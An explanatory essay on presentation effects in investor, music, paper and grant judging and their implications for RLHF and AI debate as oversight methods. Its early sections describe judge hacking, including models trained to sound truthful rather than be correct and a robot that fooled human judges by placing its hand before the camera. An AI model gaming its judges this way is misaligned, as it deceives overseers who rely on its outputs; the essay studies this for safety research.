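# Presentation effects on human judges and what they imply for AI debate as an oversight method

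## What is a presentation effect, and why does it matter for supervising AI?

A presentation effect is a change in a judge's verdict caused by how a case is presented rather than by its content. Researchers have looked for such effects among investors hearing start-up pitches, panels awarding research grants and scholars reviewing papers. These effects now matter for AI too, because developers train AI systems on judges' verdicts. In debate, a proposed method for supervising very capable systems, two systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do. If eloquence sways that judge, training may teach the systems to be eloquent rather than truthful.

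In an experiment described in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Clarke, Cornelissen and Healey (2018) filmed an actor pitching the same venture to investors in four ways. The product was a fictional device for recovering from sports injuries, according to Advisorpedia's *When you pitch an idea please gesture*. The flattest version was a technical description with few figures of speech and few gestures. The liveliest had plenty of both, and the other two had one without the other. Each investor watched only one version and believed the pitch was real. Writing for Emlyon Business School, Clarke reports that the liveliest version, with clear gestures, raised the likelihood of backing by 12% on average. Most of the effect came from the gestures, and the choice of words mattered little.

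The substance of a case is whatever bears on whether it is true, sound or likely to succeed. For the injury device, that means whether it works, what it costs to make and who would buy it. Presentation is everything else about how someone makes the case. It consists of delivery (face, voice and gesture) and the style of written text, which includes length, wording, confidence, jargon and layout.

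An identity effect, unlike a presentation effect, is a change in the verdict that comes from knowing who the author or speaker is. Irving and Askell (2019) describe a well-known example in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés, which they randomly assigned white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name changed the chance of a reply although the résumés were otherwise identical. This is strong evidence that names affect employers' responses, but it doesn't show whether employers reward good writing. People often confuse the two effects, partly because the best-known remedy for bias is blinded review, which hides the author's identity. Blinding leaves the prose unchanged, so it doesn't remove presentation effects.

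### When being swayed is a mistake

Presentation can be evidence about substance without being part of it, so a judge who responds to it is not necessarily making an error. People who take care over their slides may also take care over their accounts. Investors seem to reason this way. ESCP Business School's *What Investors Really Hear in a Startup Pitch* describes them as reading a founder's language for signs of how the founder thinks. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that listeners without expertise can also use an expert's tone, confidence and crispness to judge how far to trust the expert.

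How much presentation is worth as evidence depends on the task. A founder will have to win over customers and staff, so an investor who favors charming founders is partly selecting for a skill the company needs. But a charming explanation doesn't make a mathematical proof more valid. Judges go wrong when they give a cue more weight than its value as evidence justifies, and researchers have three main ways to look for this mistake.

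One approach is to vary the presentation and hold the content fixed, as Clarke and colleagues did with their actor. Viewers are randomly assigned to versions, so a difference in verdicts must come from the difference between versions. But the experiment cannot show that the investors who preferred the lively pitch were mistaken. It is also hard to hold the content fixed. Clarke and colleagues found that skilled gestures helped investors imagine the venture, and a gesture showing how a device fits around a knee may give the viewer information that the words left out.

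Comparing verdicts with later outcomes gives better evidence of whether judges erred. Suppose investors back any company to which they give at least a 20% chance of success, and charm raises their estimate by ten percentage points without changing the real chance. They will then fund charming founders whose real chance is only 10%, and those companies will tend to disappoint. *Persuading Investors* (Hu and Ma, 2020) looked for this pattern in videos of start-up pitches. According to its abstract, passionate, warm pitches won funding more often, and the funded companies behind them then underperformed. An outcome comparison cannot by itself establish that charm caused investors to overestimate these companies, since charming founders may differ in other ways that investors also misjudge. Averages can also mislead. Even if investors apply the same threshold to everyone, one group may do better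 because more of its members are far above it. Researchers also cannot observe how the rejected companies would have done with funding.

The remaining approach is to hide the feature and see whether accuracy improves. If judges choose better from a transcript than from a video, the face and voice were misleading them on balance. If they choose worse, the delivery was giving them information they used well. This test requires ground truth, a known correct answer for each case, which does not exist for many grants and papers. If accuracy does not change, judges may have ignored the feature, or they may have used it well as often as badly. Hiding one feature also tends to hide others. A transcript removes both the speaker's charm and the gestures that help explain the argument, so if accuracy falls, the researcher cannot tell which of them the judges needed.

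### How a verdict becomes a reward

Unlike grant panels, developers of AI systems use judges' verdicts for training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards whatever earned higher rewards. In a board game, the rules determine the reward, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers derive the reward from judgments.

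Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind gave an early demonstration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. A program searched for the reward function that best explained those choices, and the robot practised to maximise that reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about 900 judgments were enough, and they took less than an hour of the person's time.

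With language models, the systems behind chatbots, the procedure is much the same. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. Developers first teach a model to answer questions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally they train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula for the fitting step, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a score $r$ and sets

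$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If people choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time, A's score comes out one point above B's. The formula doesn't include whether either answer is true, so A gets the same point whether people chose it because it was correct or because it was worded confidently. If they chose it for its confident wording, the score rewards that wording, and the presentation effect gets into training.

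In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model, called an AI judge, makes the comparisons instead of a person. Its low price is a large part of its appeal. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes more than ten, while an AI preference costs less than a cent.

All of this works reasonably well as long as the judge can tell good work from bad. OpenAI's post also describes a case where the judges couldn't. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth.

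Harder tasks may have no equivalent of the added white lines. UK AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people giving feedback cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Irving and Askell note that a system trained on human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. Judge hacking occurs when a model learns through training to win the judge's approval without becoming more correct.

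Training can also make presentation less informative. People usually find it easier to write fluently and confidently about something they understand, but a language model can be fluent about nearly anything. Similarly, Irving and Askell point out that people who lie may give themselves away through tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time they need to invent something, and that a judge cannot count on these signs with an AI.

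Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Debate is one proposed solution.

### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI agents see the same question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The judge might be told, for example, to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and both agents are trained to win. The debate is meant for training, so afterwards a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

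"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which seems to rule out Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. She cannot switch to Hawaii, because changing her answer concedes that Bali is better than Alaska.

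The judge in this story did not need to know about passport services beforehand or hear every consideration about the two places, but would have gone wrong by stopping when Alaska looked certain. Alice wants to win, so she should raise the objection she thinks most likely to succeed. If Bob can answer it, there is some reason to think he could have answered the rest. This inference depends on Alice's skill, since a weak debater who overlooks the best objection leaves the judge with a false sense that none exists.

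Without Bob, the debate becomes consultancy, the one-sided comparison that Michael and colleagues introduced, in which a single AI argues for one answer before the judge. Suppose Alice must argue for Alaska and mentions the passport. If the judge asks whether there is any way around the problem, only Alice can reply, and she has no reason to bring up the expedited service. In the original version, the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, which Michael and colleagues intended as a worst case of training on human feedback. In their experiment, human judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy.

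Some of that gap could come from forcing the consultant to defend answers it would never have chosen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore uses a consultant that argues for its own answer. The paper compares this with a form of debate in which a proposer gives an answer and a critic says whether it agrees. In other versions, the critic always attacks the answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows how the verdict becomes a reward in this kind of debate. An AI judge votes eight times on each exchange, and if six votes go to the model that gave the answer, that model receives 0.75 and its critic 0.25.

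### The assumption underneath

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are actually 168. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test them all. So Alice must say how many of her primes lie below 500 and how many above. Since her total is wrong, at least one of those two figures is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that range in the same way, and after about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge checks. A judge limited to quick calculations can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check, by reading one agent's answer and supporting evidence. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in the class PSPACE, which is believed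 to be far larger.

The judge in that theorem is an algorithm that makes no arithmetic errors and is unaffected by how confidently Alice states her figures. The judge in the 2018 paper's one experiment was also a program, an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The debaters could choose misleading pixels, but they could not use wording to make them more persuasive. Neither result applies to a judge who can be swayed by how an argument is presented.

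With human judges, the proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This means that a true claim must be easier to defend than a false one before the particular judge. They treat this as an empirical question and think the claim may hold in some settings but not others. They hope trained debaters will convince judges through subtle arguments and counterarguments rather than "misleading salesmanship", but they admit that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous.

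Debate can still favor the truth when the judge is swayed by presentation. The same model can play both sides, so both debaters should be about equally good at phrasing, and the effect cancels out if it helps them equally. The liar gains an advantage if false answers are easier to make attractive, for instance because they are simpler, or because the honest reply needs a qualification that sounds like weakness. Irving and Askell suspect that debate would correct a judge's biases if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and worsen them if it is below. They call this only an intuition, and they do not know which side of the threshold people are on. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) have to assume an answer in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines the argument a developer might one day make that a debate-trained system is safe. One of their key assumptions is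 that human verdicts, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions put to the judge.

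## Do investors fund the pitch or the business?

Start-up investors have good reason to judge a pitch on its substance, because they have money at stake and find out within a few years which companies survived. If delivery sways even them, it probably also sways judges who never learn whether they were right.

### Guessing the winner from silent video

Chia-Jung Tsay's *Visuals Dominate Investor Decisions about Entrepreneurial Pitches* reports twelve studies of pitch competitions. She gave participants silent video, sound alone, a transcript or the full recording, and asked them to guess which entrepreneur had won each round. According to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *The Key to Attracting Venture Capitalists*, the investors who guessed best had seen only the silent video, so they knew nothing about the businesses. This is surprising because participants with the full recording saw the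 same video and could have ignored the sound. Presumably they gave the business case some weight, which made them less likely to choose the entrepreneurs the judges had picked.

The right answer in this task was whatever the judges had chosen, so a good guess shows that the silent video contained something that went along with their choices. It doesn't show that the winning companies were weak, that better ones lost, or even that the judges were responding to what they saw. If the judges chose entirely on the business plans, and founders with good plans walked on stage more confidently, silent video would still predict the winners. Wisconsin School of Business' *Entrepreneurs Need Stage Presence* describes investors as more influenced by stage presence than by content, which is more than a guessing task can establish. On the same page, Tsay suggests that the way presenters carry themselves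 "may reflect their level of preparation and commitment", which is consistent with judges choosing on content.

Tsay had used the same method earlier with classical music. The string-instrument magazine The Strad reports that 1,164 volunteers, some of them professional musicians, tried to pick the winners of ten international competitions from six-second clips of the three finalists. In one of the experiments, people who watched without sound picked the winner 46.4% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. People who could hear the music did no better than chance, although most had said that sound would matter most.

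In *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) repeated the music study with 375 people and nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips, then changed the clips twice. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

| Clips | Chance | Silent video | Sound only | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay's clips of three finalists | 33.3 | 38.7 | 29.7 | 36.4 |
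| New clips of the winner and a runner-up | 50 | 51.1 | 44.6 | 42.6 |
| Winner and a player who went out in an earlier round | 50 | 45.2 | 68.4 | 63.6 |

The effect replicated with Tsay's own clips, but at less than half its original size. With different clips of comparable performances, people who watched without sound did no better than chance. When the two players differed more in quality, people did well if they could hear the music but still no better than chance if they couldn't.

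The last row suggests one reason why judging by sight had seemed to work better than judging by sound. The finalists in a major competition all play superbly, and six seconds of sound may not be enough to tell them apart. Tsay's clips also differed in camera angle, dress and how much of the players' hands they showed, so viewers may have picked up on something other than expressive playing. Mehr and colleagues changed several things at once, so they cannot say which change removed the effect. But if people generally tend to judge music by eye, the effect should have appeared with the new clips too. *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips* reports another failed replication, this time of Tsay's follow-up study with ensembles.

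Something similar could be true of pitches. If the companies in a competition are about equally promising, the business case will have little effect on which ones win, and delivery can decide the outcome without costing the investors much. Researchers would have to follow the companies afterwards to find out whether it costs them anything.

### What became of the companies

Hu and Ma studied pitch videos in a paper published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025. According to their manuscript, they collected 1,139 videos that founders made between 2010 and 2019 to apply to five American accelerators, including Y Combinator and Techstars. An accelerator gives young companies training and a small, standard investment. Because the terms are fixed, the decision is yes or no. The typical video ran just over a minute, and the accelerators funded 97 of the applicants, or 8.5%.

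Software scored the facial expressions, voice and words in each video. It sampled ten frames a second and estimated how much happiness, sadness, anger, fear or disgust each expression showed. Founders looked happy about 17% of the time on average. The software also estimated how excited and how positive the speaker sounded, and counted terms from dictionaries of positive, negative, warm and ability-related language. Hu and Ma combined these scores into one number, the Pitch Factor, using a statistical method that finds the single scale along which the videos differ most.

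The Pitch Factor mostly measures the voice in practice, although they describe it as a measure of positivity, passion and warmth. Vocal excitement has a loading of 0.91, meaning that it and the Pitch Factor rise and fall almost together, while happy facial expressions have a loading of 0.08 and warm words 0.06. Checks against human opinion gave mixed results. When people chose the more positive of two videos, they agreed with the software nearly 90% of the time. But when individual viewers rated videos on a nine-point scale, their ratings accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the Pitch Factor, which is a weak link even allowing for the noise in single ratings.

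Founders with a higher Pitch Factor got funding more often. Those who scored one standard deviation above average, which roughly means a livelier pitch than five in six, had about an 11.5% chance of funding instead of 8.5%. The accelerators funded 12.3% of the most positive fifth of pitches and 6.1% of the least positive fifth. Negative expressions hurt founders' chances more than happy ones helped. Founders who used more words about ability and competitiveness did worse, while those who used warmer words did better.

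Snap judgments don't seem to explain this. A score based on about one second of video predicted funding on its own, but it added no predictive power once Hu and Ma included the score for the whole video. The accelerators' decisions therefore tracked something founders kept up throughout the pitch.

These are correlations across real pitches, unlike the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, which used an actor to hold the script constant. Livelier founders may simply have had better companies. When Hu and Ma controlled for founders' degrees, universities, past jobs and start-up experience, the effect shrank only from 3.0 to 2.6 points. They calculate that, under their main assumptions, hidden differences in quality would have to matter about six times as much as the measured ones to explain the effect away, or 1.7 times as much under the harshest assumption they tried. This is more reassuring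 about the founders' backgrounds than about their ideas, because none of these measures describes the product or how many people want it. The word counts raise a further problem, since a founder who talks about ability instead of friendship with customers may be making a different case, not just presenting the same one differently.

The companies' later performance makes it harder to argue that investors were rewarding quality. Among companies that had received early funding, those with a Pitch Factor one standard deviation higher were 8.9 percentage points less likely to raise further venture capital and 4.3 points less likely to have a working website. They also had roughly 15% fewer employees. Hu and Ma conclude that investors had held enthusiastic founders to a lower standard.

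The evidence for this is more limited than the evidence on funding, because it covers only 132 to 174 companies, depending on the measure. The accelerators funded only 97 companies in the whole sample, so many of these must have got their money from other investors, who may never have watched the video. Venture investors also make much of their money from a few very large successes, but these companies were young, and hardly any had been sold or listed on a stock exchange by 2019. Hu and Ma found a similar negative pattern, or no clear one, when they looked at the top tenth by funding or employment.

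### Reading bias from later performance

Economists call this kind of reasoning an outcome test. Suppose each company has a quality score for how well it will do, including any sales its founder's charm will bring in, and investors fund a company when its quality plus half its founder's positivity is at least 10. A company whose founder has positivity 4 needs a quality of only 8, while one whose founder has positivity 0 needs 10. So the weakest funded company with a cheerful founder is two points worse than the weakest with a flat founder. The investors would do better to replace it with a company of quality 9 that they turned away because its founder was flat.

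Bias shows in the borderline companies, because whether they get funded depends on where investors set the standard. Companies far above the line would get money under any sensible standard, and their quality depends on who happened to apply. An average mixes the two groups, so a researcher who compares averages can miss the bias. Suppose the funded companies with cheerful pitches have qualities of 8, 12 and 13, and those with flat pitches have 10, 10 and 11. The cheerful group has the higher average, 11 against 10.3, even though investors held it to a lower standard, accepting an 8 when the weakest funded company in the flat group was a 10.

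The opposite mistake, seeing bias where there is none, is also possible. Suppose investors ignore positivity and require quality 10 from everyone. If the cheerful companies that pass have qualities of 10, 10 and 11, and the flat ones 10, 14 and 15, the cheerful group does worse on average, 10.3 against 13, even though investors held both groups to the same standard. This is the possibility that matters for Hu and Ma, because they compare averages. Their result would appear without any bias if a few of the flat pitches came from brilliant engineers who are dull on camera.

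This could easily happen with start-ups, because their success is so uneven. Among the companies in the sample with recorded funding totals, the mean total was $12.3 million and the median was $365,000. Two of the four performance measures are yes-or-no outcomes, which one giant company cannot dominate, but even a survival rate depends on how many companies are well above the cutoff for admission. Hu and Ma acknowledge that their reading rests on assumptions about how quality is distributed in the two groups. A study with the accelerators' scores for each applicant could compare companies with cheerful and flat pitches that only just got in, but Hu and Ma's data show only whether each applicant was accepted.

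They also tested investors' beliefs more directly in an experiment with 102 management students at Yale, all of whom had taken a course in entrepreneurial finance. Each student watched ten pitches from a pool of 62, decided whether to invest in each company, and estimated its chance of surviving for three years if it got funding. They earned points for backing companies that had done well and for accurate estimates. A pitch one standard deviation more positive raised the estimated chance of survival by two percentage points, from an average of 31%. But among the companies that had actually received funding, the same difference in positivity went with a survival rate about 12 points lower.

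Hu and Ma say in the published abstract that delivery works mainly by giving investors inaccurate beliefs. In the manuscript, they attribute 82% of the bias to such beliefs and 18% to taste, meaning that students preferred to back positive founders whatever they thought of the company's chances. They calculate the 82% by multiplying the effect of beliefs on investing by the whole 13.7-point gap between what students believed and what happened. Most of that gap comes from the lower real survival rate, which the students knew nothing about. Positivity raised their estimates by only two points, which by the same calculation increased the chance of investing by about 4.4 points, compared with 6.7 points from taste. Positivity therefore changed the students' choices more through taste than through beliefs, even though mistaken beliefs account for most of the difference between these students and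 a perfectly informed investor.

The survival figure in this experiment comes from only about 30 companies. Because the students watched real pitches, the positive founders may also have said different things from the others. The experiment shows that people who liked the lively pitches were too optimistic about those companies, but it can't show how they would have judged the same companies with a duller delivery.

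### One script, two voices

Brooks, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Investors Prefer Entrepreneurial Ventures Pitched by Attractive Men*, held the script fixed. They randomly dubbed a male or a female voice over videos of two real veterinary technology ventures, which showed pictures of the business but never the founder. Each of 521 adults watched both videos and chose one venture to fund. To encourage careful choices, the researchers paid participants according to how highly a panel of twelve expert investors had rated their chosen venture. Participants chose the venture with the male voice 68% of the time. Order also mattered, with 58% choosing the venture they had watched first.

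In a further experiment, each participant watched one video and also saw a photograph of the supposed founder. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their likelihood of investing at 4.90 after hearing a man and 4.25 after hearing a woman. A photograph of an attractive founder raised the score for male speakers from 4.59 to 5.21 but made no significant difference for female speakers. Participants also rated the pitch as more fact-based and more logical when a man read it, although the facts and logic were the same. So even when judges score the logic of a case separately, their opinion of the speaker may still affect that score.

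The gender and photograph results are identity effects, like the one in the résumé experiment, so they are weak evidence on whether a better performance wins more money. The male and female narrators may also have differed in delivery, though, such as in warmth or confidence. The participants in these two experiments were not professional investors. Brooks and colleagues also studied 90 recorded pitches to professionals at three competitions, where men were about 60% more likely to succeed and attractive men did best, but there the men and women were pitching different businesses. Brooks and colleagues add that favoring men need not be irrational for someone who wants a return. If later investors and customers will discriminate against a woman's company, an early investor who expects this could profit by avoiding it, even though the choice would be unfair.

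The effect of delivery can also depend on the founders' gender. Hu and Ma found that, among the accelerator applicants, the Pitch Factor mattered about nine times as much for all-female teams as for all-male ones. In mixed teams, only the men's delivery predicted funding, though the sample was small and this result is statistically weak.

### When enthusiasm doesn't help

Other findings are more favorable to investors. Chen, Yao and Kotha (2009), in *Entrepreneur Passion and Preparedness in Business Plan Presentations*, found that preparedness, but not displayed passion, predicted funding decisions. Preparedness, meaning how much thought a founder has put into the business, is partly a matter of substance. But judges have to infer it from the pitch, so a judge who rewards it may still be rewarding delivery. As *Entrepreneurial Passion and Venture Capitalists’ Willingness to Invest* explains,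 founders who have thought hard about a venture can tell a coherent and detailed story about it, which listeners remember better and find more convincing. Entrepreneur & Innovation Exchange also reports that in crowdfunding videos, where members of the public put up the money and the founder often speaks off camera, the sound of the narrator's voice affects how prepared and how passionate the founder seems.

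Enthusiasm can even count against a founder. Dong Liu of Georgia Tech and three colleagues had 1,811 people watch 182 videos from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, with about ten viewers per video. They then hired an actor to give the same pitch with and without enthusiasm, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Entrepreneurs Should Emphasize Expertise Over Enthusiasm*. Before watching, 273 participants were told that the founder had either a lot of experience in the field or none. Enthusiasm was more likely to help when the founder seemed to be an expert. When the founder seemed inexperienced, it could look like an attempt to manipulate the audience. The abstract, reproduced by Social Science Space, describes this as attributing the enthusiasm to "impression management motives".

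One possible explanation is that experience is a costly signal, a sign of quality that a weak candidate would find hard to produce. Anybody can smile for a minute, but years of work in a field are harder to produce. That experience gives an investor some reason to believe the smile. Without it, the investor has reason to question why the founder is smiling. *The Art of Startup Pitches* (Nyilasy, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 5,300 new ventures, likewise advises founders to balance credentials with communication. Credentials give investors only limited protection, however, because founders describe their own background in an ordinary pitch, whereas the researchers supplied it in the actor experiment. A listener without expertise may be unable to tell real experience from a confident account of it.

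The amount of enthusiasm matters too. In an earlier study, Liu and other colleagues used software to analyze 1,460 Kickstarter pitches. Georgia Tech's *Entrepreneurs Excitement and Enthusiasm* reports that the length of time a founder stayed at peak excitement helped predict success, and that staying there too long hurt. Liu suggests that backers see prolonged high excitement as a sign of over-optimism. Washington State University's *Expressing variety of emotions earns entrepreneurs funding* (2021) reports that a mixture of emotions did well in nearly 500 other crowdfunding pitches. An angry expression can convey how much a founder cares about a problem, while constant smiling can seem insincere.

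In *Composure Helps Founders Win Investors' Hearts*, Jialu Ma (not the Ma who co-wrote with Hu) reaches a similar view from 652 pitch videos. Founders did better with steady, low to moderately high emotional energy, especially if they looked older. Voices full of anger, fear or surprise could captivate investors at first and then lose their effect. Composure mattered particularly when investors asked questions, when founders' emotions are more spontaneous.

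These results are closer to those of Hu and Ma than they first appear. The accelerator results come from a model in which more positivity always moves the chance of funding in the same direction, so it would not detect a decline at the very top of the scale. The audiences also differ. A Kickstarter backer is often buying a product from a stranger and may worry most about whether it will arrive. And investors who prefer composure to excitement are still responding to delivery. Founders can rehearse a calm manner too, and unless calm founders go on to run better companies, rewarding calm does not help investors choose between businesses.

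Studies that also vary the quality of the proposal provide better evidence that people attend to substance. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes experiments in which viewers ranging from undergraduates to experienced MBA candidates watched crowdfunding videos, some made with actors. More sophisticated viewers gave more weight to the project's innovativeness relative to the passion on display. Passion still substantially raised the amount viewers pledged.

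*Content vs Design in Startup Pitch Decks* (2025) examines slides without the founder's face or voice. Decks that were easy to read influenced investors' first reactions, but only the quality of the content raised their stated likelihood of investing. That is encouraging, although a first reaction can affect whether a busy investor finishes reading a deck.

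## Do grant panels and paper reviewers reward the writing?

Reviewers of papers and grant proposals have only text to go by, as do judges of a debate between language models. This makes reviewing a closer comparison than hearing a pitch. Reviewers also know the field, whereas many people judging a very capable AI system's arguments would not. If style sways reviewers anyway, subject knowledge alone is not enough to protect against it.

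### The same papers, before and after editing

In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) had professional editors rewrite 30 economics papers to test whether readers reward better writing. The papers were by 22 PhD students in New Zealand, only four of whom were native English speakers. One editor improved the structure, for example by rearranging the introduction, and another polished the sentences. Together they spent about six hours on each paper. The students then checked that the editors had kept their meaning.

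Thirty economists, all experienced referees, each judged five original papers and five edited ones, and nobody saw both versions of the same paper. They did not know about the editing, and only six guessed afterwards that the study was about writing. They typically spent four and a half minutes on a paper, so the experiment resembles a quick screening for a conference more than a full review.

The economists rated the edited papers about 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.2 standard deviations. Their stated chance of accepting a paper for a conference rose by 8.4 percentage points, from 58.8%. Their estimate of its chance of being published in a good journal rose by 4.1 percentage points, from 33.1%. They also said they would be less likely to reject the edited papers outright as journal editors, but that difference could be due to chance.

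A separate group of 18 writing experts thought the edited papers were 1.2 points better written. The economists' ratings of the writing rose by only about 0.4 points, no more than their ratings of the paper as a whole. The editing evidently raised their opinion of the research as well as the writing. In the experiment by Brooks and colleagues, people who heard a man's voice read a pitch likewise found its logic better.

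Feld and colleagues tried to hold the research fixed. The editors had no training in economics and were told not to change the content, and the researchers checked the students' revisions afterwards. If one version of a paper showed the author's name and university, so did the other, so an identity effect cannot explain the result. But the editors also followed a guideline to include the research question, method and main findings in the abstract and to remove needless hedging. Someone with less than five minutes could probably learn more about the research from the edited version, and removing a hedge makes a claim slightly stronger. So the gain may have come partly from economists finding the substance more easily and partly from their liking the prose.

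The experiment had no independent measure of the papers' quality, so we can't know which set of verdicts was better. Clumsy English may have hidden good work in the originals, in which case the editing made the economists' judgments more accurate. Feld and colleagues also consider clear writing part of a paper's quality, since other people have to use the paper.

The gain in conference acceptance was 11.1 points for the worse-written half of the papers and 5.8 points for the better-written half, a difference that could easily be chance. Two of the three researchers worked for the firm that did the editing, so they had an interest in the result. But the team had registered the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results.

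For scale, Feld and colleagues cite a study of one economics journal in which having once been an editor's colleague raised an author's chance of avoiding desk rejection by 3.7 percentage points. The outcomes are too different to compare directly, but the effect of six hours of editing seems to be about as large as that of some forms of favoritism.

The only earlier experiment of this kind that they found pointed the other way. In 1980 J. Scott Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and academics thought less of the better-written versions. Four papers is a very small sample, Armstrong was not a professional editor, and tastes may have changed since then. Still, some judges may take difficult prose as a sign of depth, and for them the presentation effect would favor obscure writing.

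### Promotional words in grant proposals

Grant applicants now praise their own work much more than they used to. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) examined 901,717 abstracts of successful applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research. It found 130 promotional adjectives that had become more common between 1985 and 2020. All of these applications succeeded, so the trend cannot show whether the adjectives helped.

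To test whether grant panels reward the writing, researchers need rejected proposals as well as funded ones. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, obtained 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and another 3,210 that one American university had sent to the NIH and the National Science Foundation. They counted uses of 139 promotional words, such as "unique", "revolutionary" and "fundamental", which make up about 1% of the words in a typical proposal. At the Danish foundation, the estimated chance of funding rose from 11% for proposals with the fewest promotional words to 21% for those with the most. The estimates adjust for the applicant's age, gender and record, and for the proposal's readability.

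Few proposals are at either extreme, though, and the usual difference between funded and rejected proposals is tiny. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), promotional words made up 1.02% of the funded medical proposals at the same foundation and 0.98% of the rejected ones. In a proposal of average length, that is about one extra word. Using one standard deviation more promotional language than average would raise an applicant's estimated chance of funding from about 17% to about 20%. The applicant's past publications and grants mattered much more. The two studies share many researchers and use files from the same funder and years, so they do not independently confirm each other.

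No one varied the words in a real competition, so these are correlations, and some of the words may convey facts as well as promote the work. Millar and colleagues put a word on the list if a more neutral one could replace it without changing the information in the sentence, as when "a revolutionary innovation" becomes "a different innovation". But the list includes "international", "largest" and "reproducible". If a project has laboratories in five countries, "international" is a factual description, and a panel may have good reason to care about it.

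Proposals with more promotional language also tended to be more novel. Peng and colleagues measured novelty from each proposal's bibliography, scoring a proposal higher if it cited journals that researchers rarely cite together. Each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with a novelty score 1.4 points higher, and the median score was about 8. Applicants who call their work novel are therefore more likely to have combined ideas in an unusual way, so a reviewer has some reason to give the word weight.

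However, the novelty score did not predict funding. If panels had used promotional language to find and fund the newest ideas, the more novel proposals should have won more often. The score is a crude measure, and reviewers may have seen kinds of originality that a bibliography doesn't reveal. But on this evidence, promotional language was a sign of novelty that didn't help panels choose novel work.

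The papers that funded researchers went on to publish reflect better on the panels. Peng and colleagues used journal impact factors, which measure how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles. Projects whose proposals contained 2% promotional words led to papers in journals with an estimated average impact factor of 8.6, compared with 6.9 for those with 1%. Hu and Ma found the reverse among start-ups, where companies with livelier pitches did worse after funding. The grant result gives no sign that panels held promotional applicants to a lower standard, although an average over all funded projects can mislead for the same reasons as an average over funded companies.

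The outcome is also less independent than a company's survival, because editors and reviewers decide which journal a paper gets into, and someone who writes a promotional proposal probably writes promotional papers. If that style impressed both sets of judges, the later success would seem to confirm the panel's decision even if the research was no better.

Peng and colleagues ran an experiment on a language model rather than on reviewers. They replaced the promotional words in grant proposals with neutral synonyms and had the model rate how positive the text sounded. When all the promotional words were replaced, the model rated 92% of the NIH proposals as less positive. This result was almost inevitable, because the researchers had chosen less promotional synonyms. Positive tone also doesn't seem to explain the link between promotional words and funding. Once the analysis included the count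 of promotional words, a proposal's overall tone no longer predicted whether it was funded.

Wording can also contribute to score gaps between groups when applicants' names are hidden. In a 2019 working paper, *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray studied nearly 6,800 anonymous proposals from American applicants to the Gates Foundation. Women received lower scores than men, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the words in the titles and descriptions. Women more often used narrow words, which are specific to particular topics, while men more often used broad words, which appear across many topics. Reviewers gave higher scores to proposals with broad wording.

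The features of the text that predicted higher scores did not predict better results afterwards. This reflects worse on reviewers than the evidence on promotional words does, because they seem to have rewarded a cue that could not help them identify which projects would succeed. But the link between wording and scores is only a correlation. A proposal that uses broad words may describe a broader project, and reviewers may have wanted one, so style may not explain all of the difference in scores.

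### How much room a weak signal leaves

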